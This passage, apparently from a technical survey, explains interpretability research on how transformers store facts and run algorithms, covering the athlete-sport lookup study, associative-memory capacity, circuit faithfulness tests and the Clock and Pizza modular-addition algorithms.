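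The same directions already gave about 90% accuracy at layer 6. The team then cut the prompt down to a start marker and the name, and replaced the output of every attention block from layer 2 upwards with an average. With both changes, accuracy was 94% if they kept enough feed-forward layers and 85% if they stopped at layer 6. So the model looks up the sport when it processes the name, even if nothing in the prompt mentions sport.

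Layers 0 and 1 mainly join the tokens of a name. Their attention heads bring the first name's vector to the position of the surname, and for two-token names, adding one vector per token works almost as well. This left a much smaller network to explain, which adds two vectors, passes the sum through feed-forward layers 2 to 6, and reads off one of three sports, though those five layers still contain about 50,000 neurons.

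### Two explanations of the lookup

A single neuron can detect a combination of tokens. If one input is 1 for "Michael" and another is 1 for "Jordan", ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is positive only when both are present. Having one neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so the Google DeepMind team's simplest hypothesis was that each neuron detects many names, and each name activates its own set of neurons. These neurons would output, in a single step, everything the model has stored about the person. The team tested three of its predictions, and all three failed.

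If every neuron works directly from the name's tokens, the five layers shouldn't depend on one another. The researchers cut the connections between pairs of layers by replacing what one passed to the other with an average. Performance fell, especially when they cut connections from layer 2.

The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model had learned about Michael Jordan, including his shirt number, 23, and his role in the film *Space Jam*, and ablated the neurons one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between 1984, when Jordan entered the NBA draft, and 1992, when he played at the Olympics.

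Finally, the neurons that feed the read-out should themselves detect the combination of names. The researchers measured this with a quantity they call the non-linear excess:

excess = A(Michael Jordan) − A(other first name, Jordan) − A(Michael, other surname) + A(neither)

Here A is the average activation for names of each kind. A neuron that adds up evidence from the two tokens has an excess of zero. One that fires only for the combination has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that fires for either name has an excess of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. In the median case, about 23% of a neuron's excess came from its own activation function. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had done most of the combining.

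The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", has two stages. The first layers scramble a name's summed tokens into a vector almost unrelated to that of any other name, and later layers match this vector to a sport. Without the scrambling, a neuron whose key matches both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also have to match at least one of the made-up names Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, because the vectors for the two real names have the same sum as those for the two made-up ones.

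The pure form of this hypothesis predicts that a classifier will do no better than chance during the scrambling layers and then improve suddenly. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones from the start, although pure scrambling would treat all names alike. On the other hand, the outputs of most of the layers had lost 60% to 70% of the additive structure. The team concluded that the pure version was false and that a weaker one, in which early layers both scramble names and add some information about the sport, was very hard to test.

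They did find one readable neuron, in layer 5, that responded more strongly to baseball players. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it was more active for the baseball player 89% of the time. Ablating it raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.167 to 0.284 on baseball players. But part of what it did was amplify information that earlier layers had already supplied, and it also fired for "External" in "External Links".

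### Why there may be nothing more to find

In a later post in the series, the Google DeepMind team argued that they should have expected this failure. They defined pure memorisation as a task in which known examples don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't help to predict Donovan Mitchell's. An algorithm has readable intermediate steps because many inputs share properties that help to determine the answer. An image classifier, for instance, can detect edges before it identifies objects. The inputs in pure memorisation share no such properties. Many athletes have the first name George, but that barely helps to predict their sports.

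One can still describe each neuron exactly with a table of its activation for every athlete, say 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network combines thousands of these tables to produce its output, and training has adjusted them so that the right sport gets the highest total. This description is accurate but no shorter than the list of facts.

The argument rules out intermediate steps that mean something about athletes, but not steps that mean something about the lookup, such as the scrambled vector in the second hypothesis, which would work like an address. The team acknowledged this but saw no efficient way to search for such schemes, since every hypothesis they rejected had many close variants. Their data also gave them little evidence about the mechanism. The sports of 1,500 athletes amount to at most 1,500 × log₂ 3, or about 2,400 bits, while the five layers have roughly 260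 million weights, most of which must serve other purposes. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to interpret, even though the researchers knew everything the networks had learned.

Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early layers as a black box that converts a name of several tokens into a single vector, and studying what that vector represents and how later layers use it. In the online discussion, LawrenceC supported their pessimism with the more extreme example of canary strings, random sequences that people put into documents to detect whether a model has trained on them. Language models can often reproduce these strings even though they have no structure to exploit, whereas an athlete's name might at least contain a clue. LawrenceC hoped that no interesting reasoning depends much on this kind of memorisation.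 If so, researchers could understand the circuits that use facts without understanding how the model retrieves them.

Another commenter, WCargo, asked whether the five layers might be doing the same computation in parallel, each with a different arrangement of neurons. Nanda replied that if they were, cutting the connections between them would do less damage. Roger Dearnaley proposed retraining the layers to change one athlete's sport, checking which weights changed, and repeating this many times. Nanda objected that this can't distinguish rewriting a fact from adding a new one that overrides it, a problem that also affects ROME. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" but still trusted the analysis of the circuit around the lookup.

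### Tables and rules

The difference between a fact and a calculation can be expressed in bits. There are 10,000 ways to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99, with answers from 0 to 198. Each of the 199 possible answers takes log₂ 199, or about 7.64, bits to write down, so a table of all 10,000 results takes about 76,000 bits. The schoolbook procedure for addition replaces the table with a few lines of instructions.

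A table of 10,000 unrelated facts with 199 possible answers is just as long, but almost certainly has no such replacement. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ descriptions more than ten bits shorter. So any given compression method can shorten fewer than one in a thousand random tables by more than ten bits.

The same contrast explains why addition has intermediate steps to find. The units produce a carry in 4,500 of the 10,000 sums, so a network that computes the carry once can use it in nearly half the table. With unrelated facts, no property of the question is useful in this way. A given model may not use the carry rule, although small networks trained on modular addition can learn a general procedure.

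Most real facts fall in between, in a category the Google DeepMind team calls "memorisation with rules of thumb". To form English plurals, one can add an "s" to most nouns and memorise exceptions such as "children". A person's name may similarly hint at their native language. Suppose there are eight equally likely languages, so each person's language takes 3 bits to record. If the name makes one language 90% likely and the other seven share the remaining 10% equally, only about 0.75 bits remain. A model could then have a readable intermediate step, such as recognising an Italian-sounding name, and would have to memorise only the exceptions.

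Matching athletes to their sports was not pure memorisation either. A classifier that saw only the last token of the name did better than an uninformed guess, and the model may also have picked up links between the cultural origin of names and sports. The argument against intermediate steps therefore applies only to the part of the task that such hints don't explain. The team thought this was most of the task, because the model was much more accurate than they expected from hints alone.

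Bojie Li makes a similar point in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) about the year an institution was founded. Even if the year is known to lie between 1500 and 2025, choosing among the roughly 500 possibilities takes about 9 bits. Li tested models on 1,400 questions chosen to have answers that can't be worked out, many of them about obscure researchers and institutions. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. Newer models pack more general capability into the same number of weights. If this also applied to facts, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 0.0129 a month. In 100 models with known release dates, the estimated rise was 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models may have trained on fewer obscure facts, which would hide some improvement in storage, but the result fits the view that arbitrary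 facts can't be compressed the way procedures can.

The weights may also show this difference. Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* describes some directions in which changing the weights affects the model's loss on very few examples, as one would expect for memorised data. Changing them in other directions affects many examples, because the model uses the mechanisms there for many inputs.

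### Many facts in one matrix

Even if a lookup has no meaningful steps, we can still ask how a network fits so many facts into its weights. An old design for a memory stores them all on top of one another in a single matrix. As in ROME, let each fact be a pair of whole vectors, a key k for the question and a value v for the answer. The matrix is the sum of the products of these pairs:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

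If the keys have length one, presenting the key of fact j gives

Wk_j = v_j + the sum of (k_i · k_j) v_i over all other facts i

The first term is the right answer, and the rest is interference. The interference is zero if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but at most d keys can be in d dimensions. A random vector of length one has its squared length spread evenly over d directions on average, so random keys overlap slightly, with a squared overlap (k_i · k_j)² that averages 1/d. If the values are also random vectors of length one, they point in unrelated directions, so the squared lengths of the N − 1 unwanted terms add up to about (N − 1)/d. The interference therefore has a length of about √(N/d), which is 0.31 for 100 facts in 1,024 dimensions, compared with 1 for the right answer.

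The matrix can store more than about d facts, even though the interference is then longer than the answer, because a language model doesn't need to reproduce the value exactly. It only has to give the right token a higher score than any other. The interference is spread over all d directions, so the part along any one wrong answer is only about √N/d. With 10,000 facts in the matrix, the interference has a length of 3.1, but a typical wrong answer scores about 0.1 above or below zero, while the right one scores about 1. The highest wrong score would usually be only about 0.4.

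Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the capacity of such a matrix is proportional to d², its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds only if each fact has its own answer. If many facts share an answer, as with three sports, their small overlaps all add to the same score and the capacity can drop to about d. A feed-forward layer can avoid this limit because its non-linear function can shrink small overlaps. For example, squaring an overlap of 0.03 reduces it to 0.0009 but leaves a perfect match at 1. Nichani and colleagues showed that a layer with m neurons can store a number of facts roughly proportional to m × d, and so to its number of weights.

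This kind of storage, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons or dimensions, is called superposition. If facts are stored this way, they should be spread over many neurons. In a feed-forward layer's second matrix, the key is the list of neuron activations, and each column is one neuron's value vector. By the formula for W, each column is a mixture of the answers to all N facts, weighted by how active the neuron is for each fact. If 1,024 neurons are about equally active, each supplies about a thousandth of any answer. Giving every fact its own neuron would avoid interference but limit the layer to 1,024 facts.

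Trained models seem to fall between these extremes. The four or so neurons that Dai and colleagues silenced for each fact had a much larger effect than they would if thousands contributed equally, but Yu and Ananiadou had to remove hundreds to eliminate an answer almost completely. Tasks with a general rule may need fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, a rule that applies to countless sentences.

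### How much a model can hold

Any memory that stores N independent facts, each with M equally likely answers, needs at least N × log₂ M bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested how close trained models come to this limit, using generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They drew the details at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. A birth date takes 16.0 bits, a birth city 7.6, a university 8.2, a degree subject 6.6 and an employer 8.0. The city where a person works takes none, because it is always where the employer has its headquarters. The pronoun adds one bit, so each person requires about 48 bits, plus a few for the name.

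Models that had seen each fact 1,000 times in training stored about 2 bits per weight, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. Models that had seen each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight. Reducing the precision of each weight to 8 bits did not reduce the amount stored, so the models used a quarter of the available space. The table of 501,501 subtractions in the running example takes about 10 bits per entry, so at 2 bits per weight it would need only about 2.5 million of Llama3-8B's eight billion weights.

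These figures also show how inefficient it would be to give every fact its own neuron. A neuron in Pythia-2.8b has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights. At 2 bits per weight, the neuron could hold about 10,000 bits, enough for about 200 of the invented biographies.

The capacity results apply to attention as well as to feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without feed-forward layers stored close to 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either attention or the feed-forward layer, and in their trained models, more of one could make up for less of the other. So if real models rely on feed-forward layers for recall, the reason must be how they are built and trained.

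Some researchers have tried to understand these layers by constructing them directly from a list of facts, without training. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer with two parts. The first maps each key to a short code for its answer, and the second expands the code into a full vector. The code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of answers, which keeps the number of weights close to the theoretical minimum when the answers' vectors are well separated. Trained layers still needed only about a twentieth as many weights as the constructed ones.

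Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, reduced this gap to between 6 and 10 times. ("Hebbian" refers to the sum of products above.) In the simplest version of their design, the layer's input weights are random and the output weights hold all the facts. This resembles hash and lookup, since the random weights scramble each key and the output weights match the result to an answer. For F facts, m neurons and random keys and values, the right answer's lead over every other is at least

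1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. With m equal to d, the second term is the earlier √N/d with an extra factor to cover the worst case among many answers. A lead just above zero is enough if the layer receives exact keys, but attention supplies slightly inaccurate ones, so a transformer needs a larger lead to use the layer reliably. Dugan and colleagues had likewise found that layers that packed in more facts were harder for a transformer to use.

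Because researchers know every fact such a layer stores, they can edit facts by replacing the whole layer. In a one-layer transformer trained on books and their authors, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts this way and scored 0.999 out of 1 on a combined test of whether the edits worked and the other facts stayed the same. The best conventional editing method scored 0.550. But they had trained this transformer around a layer that stored only those facts, whereas in a pretrained language model, the layers that recall facts also do other work.

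## How is an algorithm located, and how is the result tested?

Addition by a rule involves intermediate quantities such as the carry, so researchers looking for an algorithm have to find both the components that perform the computation and the quantities those components pass along. They can look for the components with the same patching and ablation they use for facts, but they need an additional kind of test for the quantities.

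### From a task to a circuit

The search for an algorithm starts with a task that has many inputs. A procedure should work on inputs that played no part in the search, so researchers can test the result on new ones. A single fact, such as the capital of Ireland, has no unseen cases, because the question can only be reworded. To find the components for arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues drew 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations, and another 100 for each to evaluate what they had found. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so that the search would pick out components responsible for right answers.

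The next step is to compare prompts that differ in one quantity. To look for the units borrow in 226 - 68, one could compare it with 226 - 64, where the units need no borrow. This also changes the last digit of the second number, so the activation of a component that only tracks that digit would change too. Comparing 226 - 68 with 226 - 67 separates the two possibilities, because the digit changes but the borrow stays. If a component carries the borrow, its activation should change when the 8 becomes a 4 but not when it becomes a 7. Facts don't allow such fine comparisons, because a researcher can replace Ireland with France but can't alter part of the name "Ireland" and predict how the capital will change.

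The researcher then patches each component with its activation from the other prompt and measures the effect. Nikankin and colleagues average two relative changes:

effect = ½ × [(P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r)]

Here r is the right answer to the original prompt, r′ is the right answer to the other prompt, and the asterisk marks probabilities after patching. If patching halves the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and doubles that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.02, both terms equal 1, and so does the effect. Averaging over many pairs gives higher scores to components that matter throughout the task. A component that mattered for only one sum would have an average effect near zero, although a researcher trying to locate a fact would be looking for that kind of component.

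Zeroing neurons can affect a model's answer about a fact even if they carry no information specific to that fact. Replacing their activations with those from other prompts also helps to detect this. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small model Qwen3-0.6B that strongly affected its answers to two-option questions about capitals. Zeroing them reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The same neurons mattered for reworded questions and for questions about other capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the answers hardly changed, because the activations were nearly the same every time. The model needed the signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that it contained anything about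 a particular capital.

The components with large effects and their connections form a candidate circuit. Checking every connection by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. One, ACDC, starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the connections that have the least effect when patched. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients. Yao and colleagues built their knowledge circuits by similar pruning.

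To find out how much of the model's performance a circuit accounts for, Nikankin and colleagues replace everything outside it with average activations and calculate its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(full model) − N(nothing))

N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. To measure N(nothing), they replace every component with its average. N(full model) is 1 because they use only prompts that the model gets right. Suppose N is 0.4 with nothing left intact and 0.94 with the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then (0.94 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 0.9. Subtracting N(nothing) ensures that an empty circuit scores zero, so what all arithmetic prompts have in common doesn't raise its score. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B had an average faithfulness of 0.96.

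A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still give the wrong answer. In the example, faithfulness is 0.9, but N is below 1, so some other token has a higher logit than the correct answer and the circuit would get this prompt wrong. The score also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work in which seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation greatly changed faithfulness. Makou and colleagues found that circuits appeared up to 85 percentage points more accurate when they included every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections.

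Even perfect faithfulness would show only that the circuit is enough to produce the answers. A circuit that contained a table of sums could score as well as one that subtracted.

### Swapping intermediate quantities

To show that a circuit carries out a procedure, a researcher writes the procedure down, specifies which activations hold each intermediate quantity, and swaps those activations between runs. The hypothesis passes this test, called an interchange intervention, if the model's answers change as the procedure predicts. Makou and colleagues explain that the test is activation patching described in terms of causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for comparing a network with a simpler model of what it computes.

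Suppose someone thinks that a certain group of neurons carries the units borrow. They run the model on 229 - 64, where the units need no borrow, and copy these neurons' activations into a run on 226 - 68, which needs one. In the schoolbook procedure, removing the borrow leaves the units digit of the answer at 8 but changes the tens digit from 5 to 6, so the model should answer 168. This is wrong for both prompts, whose correct answers are 165 and 158, so it would be hard to explain unless the neurons carried the borrow and the rest of the model used it as the procedure requires.

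Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. A score of 1 means that the model and the procedure respond identically to every swap. Researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample because there are too many combinations to try them all (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*).

A single fact doesn't allow such a strict test. If a researcher copies a representation of "Paris" over one of "Dublin" and the model outputs "Paris", the model may have retrieved a fact, or the copy may have just overwritten the answer. The test can't distinguish these explanations because there is no answer other than "Paris" or "Dublin" for a hypothesis to predict.

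Researchers can also begin with a candidate algorithm and search the network for activations that behave like the algorithm's intermediate quantities. Distributed Alignment Search does this with gradient descent and can find a quantity spread over many neurons. But this flexibility can also produce more false matches, and Makelov and colleagues showed that an optimised direction can affect the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

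### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Nanda, Chan and colleagues, gives one of the most complete accounts of an algorithm in a transformer. They trained small transformers on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Their main model had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 feed-forward neurons. It received two numbers and an equals sign, each as a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 7 comes just before 8.

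There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers trained the model on 30% of them. The model soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. It can't have memorised answers to almost 9,000 pairs it had never seen, so it must have learned some general procedure.

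The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found resembles addition on a clock, where the modulus is 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer, since 7 + 8 is 15, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

A network can represent an angle by its cosine and sine, the coordinates of a point on a circle. They are −0.866 and −0.5 for 7, and −0.5 and −0.866 for 8. If a and b are the two angles, these identities give the coordinates of their sum:

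cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

For 7 + 8, the cosine is 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, which are the coordinates of 90 degrees. The network still has to turn this point into a score for every possible answer. If c is the angle of a candidate answer, its score is

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c

The score is highest when c equals the sum. It is 1 for 3 o'clock, the right answer, and −1 for 9 o'clock. But 4 o'clock is 30 degrees from 3 o'clock and scores 0.866, so one circle separates the two only weakly. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998.

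Adding scores from several circles solves this problem. On the other circles, each hour covers a larger angle, so numbers that are neighbours on the ordinary clock can be far apart. The table gives the scores of all 12 candidates for 7 + 8 with steps of 30, 90 and 150 degrees.

| Candidate answer | 30° steps | 90° steps | 150° steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.866 | 0 | −0.866 | 0 |
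| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.866 | 0 | 0.866 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The lead over the nearest rival grows from 0.134 to 3. The main network used five such circles. Nanda and colleagues identify each by its frequency, which is the number of full turns that 113 steps make. The five frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A candidate 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998 on the circle with frequency 14 but −0.990 on the circle with frequency 35.

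McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies needed to give the correct answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The proof assumes idealised neurons, but the number of frequencies in their trained networks followed the same pattern.

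### From the weights to the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues matched each step of this procedure to a part of the network. They found the circles with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves. Only six frequencies were noticeably present in the numbers' token vectors, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

The identities require the network to multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the vectors it copies by its attention weights. If the weights vary as a wave in one number and the copied vectors vary as a wave in the other, the output contains the product of the two waves. Two of the four heads worked this way, while the other two mainly amplified the original waves.

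The feed-forward neurons also helped form the products. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made of sines and cosines of one frequency, and products of two of them, explained over 85% of the variation in the activation. These neurons fell into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, for example, affected the logits almost entirely through waves of that frequency. Unlike knowledge neurons, each of these neurons follows a wave across all 12,769 pairs instead of belonging to a particular sum.

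The path from the neurons to the logits depended almost entirely on ten directions in activation space, a cosine and a sine direction for each of five frequencies. Along each direction, the activations closely matched the cosine or sine of the summed angles. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

An algorithm that fits well could still miss something the network needs, so the researchers replaced parts of the network with the values the algorithm predicts, or removed whatever the algorithm doesn't use. They measured performance by the loss, which would be about 4.7 for a model that gave all 113 answers the same probability.

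| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the activations that express the cosine and sine of the sum | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the feed-forward activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

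The lower losses make little practical difference because the model was already almost certain of every correct answer. More importantly, the researchers could discard nearly everything outside the proposed algorithm without harming the model's performance, while removing just ten directions made it worse than giving every answer equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, but removing any one of the other 51 did not. The hypothesis here specified what the activations should be, whereas in an ablation of knowledge neurons it predicts only that the right answer will become less likely.

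Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. The frequencies mostly differed between networks, so the algorithm varied less than the components and values that carried it out.

This model also memorised its training pairs before it learned a general rule, and it had done so by about 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, its results on the unseen pairs barely improved, but the circuit was already forming. Nanda and colleagues showed this by removing the five frequencies from the logits at different stages and testing the model on its training pairs. The removal hurt performance more as training went on, so the model was relying less on memory even for sums that it had memorised. Between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the memorised solution faded and performance on unseen pairs jumped.

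The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once the general circuit worked, it could do the whole task with smaller weights than the memorised solution needed. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the change never happened.

This late jump in performance is known as grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls it the controlled setting where researchers have most fully shown that internal measures can track a mechanism as it forms. Such measures usually work only in retrospect, because researchers must understand the finished mechanism before they can look for it in earlier versions of the model. Nanda and colleagues couldn't have used theirs to predict when the jump would happen.

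### A different algorithm for the same sums

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm described above, which they call Clock. In another network, they fixed the attention weights so that attention treated both numbers alike. This network also arranged the numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. They call this algorithm Pizza.

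On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3. The point halfway between 7 and 8 lies in the direction of 225 degrees from the centre, and the point halfway between 1 and 2 lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs that sum to 3 have their midpoints on this same line through the centre, and pairs that sum to 4 have theirs on a line 15 degrees further round. To find the answer, the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, which is the same as determining which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in.

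The two ends of a line must lead to the same answer, so the network has to ignore the sign of the coordinates. It can do this with absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can easily produce because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The expression |cos t| − |sin t| is also close to cos 2t, so combining absolute values roughly doubles the angle. This turns the line at 45 degrees into the answer at 90. Pizza therefore doesn't need attention to multiply the two numbers' coordinates. Its score for a candidate is approximately

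|cos((a − b) / 2)| × cos(a + b − c)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock score. The distance is 0.966 for 7 and 8 but 0 for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8, 10 and 12. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another.

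This weakness let Zhong and colleagues tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's logits. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, so a fairly good fit to one algorithm doesn't rule out another.

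The researchers then varied the strength of attention between the two designs. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two, and many others used neither in a clean form. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the trained one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged their numbers in circles. Zhong and colleagues left the other networks for future study. So even for a task this simple, we can't assume that an algorithm found in one network is the one another network uses.

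### Many explanations of one network

Experiments could distinguish Clock from Pizza, but Méloux and colleagues found that the usual tests don't always single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", for instance, or as "A without B, or B without A".

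The network was small enough for an exhaustive search, which found 85 circuits that each reproduced its answers perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with their activations. Another search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. It found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

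As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't resolve the ambiguity. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

It is unusually easy to find several explanations for how a network computes XOR. The task has only four possible inputs and a one-bit answer, so a false hypothesis can easily predict the result of a swap by luck. In the subtraction example, by contrast, the predicted answer of 168 is one of about a thousand possible answers. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ from their small networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in large models.

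There is evidence that it persists in language models, at least for circuits. Yavuz studied questions that chain two facts, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the clearest cases, patching 12 neurons with activations from a simpler question about the country made the model answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across three models, such patches made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

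Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the model's preference. This was more common when the model was less confident in its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such alternatives. A large network contains so many possible circuits that some with little overlap must produce almost the same output, and small differences in output won't change the answer if the right one has a clear lead. The circuits found also depend on whether they are made of whole components or neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits of whole components were similar across examples of a task but also across unrelated tasks,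 because they shared largely the same feed-forward layers. Circuits of neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that rewording the prompts also changes the circuit that a search finds, and proposes a way to guarantee some stability.

### Do explanations have to be unique?

One reply is that circuits with different connections may do the same computation. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of tokens followed by the start of the same sequence, and has to supply the next token. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, some with common tokens and others with rarer ones. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits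 kept at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between common and rare tokens also gave no sign of different computations.

Such a result would mean little if the tests couldn't detect a difference. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and answering from memory after another. Their tests correctly found that the two rules relied on different circuits. But copying is a narrow task, and the reply doesn't hold in every case. *Explanation Multiplicity* tested whether its alternative circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they weren't.

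Another reply is that different algorithms may be versions of the same more general one. McCracken and colleagues argue this for Clock and Pizza using the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 after division by 3 and a remainder of 3 after division by 4, and 3 is the only hour with both remainders. In the table above, the circle with 90-degree steps picks out the hours with a remainder of 3 after division by 4, giving its highest scores to 3, 7 and 11.

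The number 113 is prime, so it can't be split up in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks use an approximate version instead. Each neuron in the first layer responds to a set of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the right answer is where many of these sets overlap. They found such neurons in Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention.

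This more general description fits all three types because it leaves out how a network combines the two numbers. That omission is reasonable for explaining why training keeps producing similar neurons. It makes the description less useful for predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing some of its circles, because Clock and Pizza then make different mistakes.

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If people want an explanation only to predict or control a model, two incompatible ones can both be good enough. In reply to Makelov and colleagues, other researchers similarly argued that a direction that reliably changes a model's behaviour is useful even if it misrepresents the normal mechanism. But this means giving up the claim that the model follows the proposed steps, which is usually the point of looking for an algorithm. For those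 who want to keep that claim, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests, including a requirement to account for the components that an explanation leaves out.

### How far full accounts have got

Nanda and colleagues analysed their one-layer network largely by hand and expected that larger models would need automated methods. In pretrained language models, researchers have found faithful circuits for particular tasks, including arithmetic, and have described many of the neurons in them. No one has explained a large model's behaviour as completely as that of the small network, which performs modular addition.

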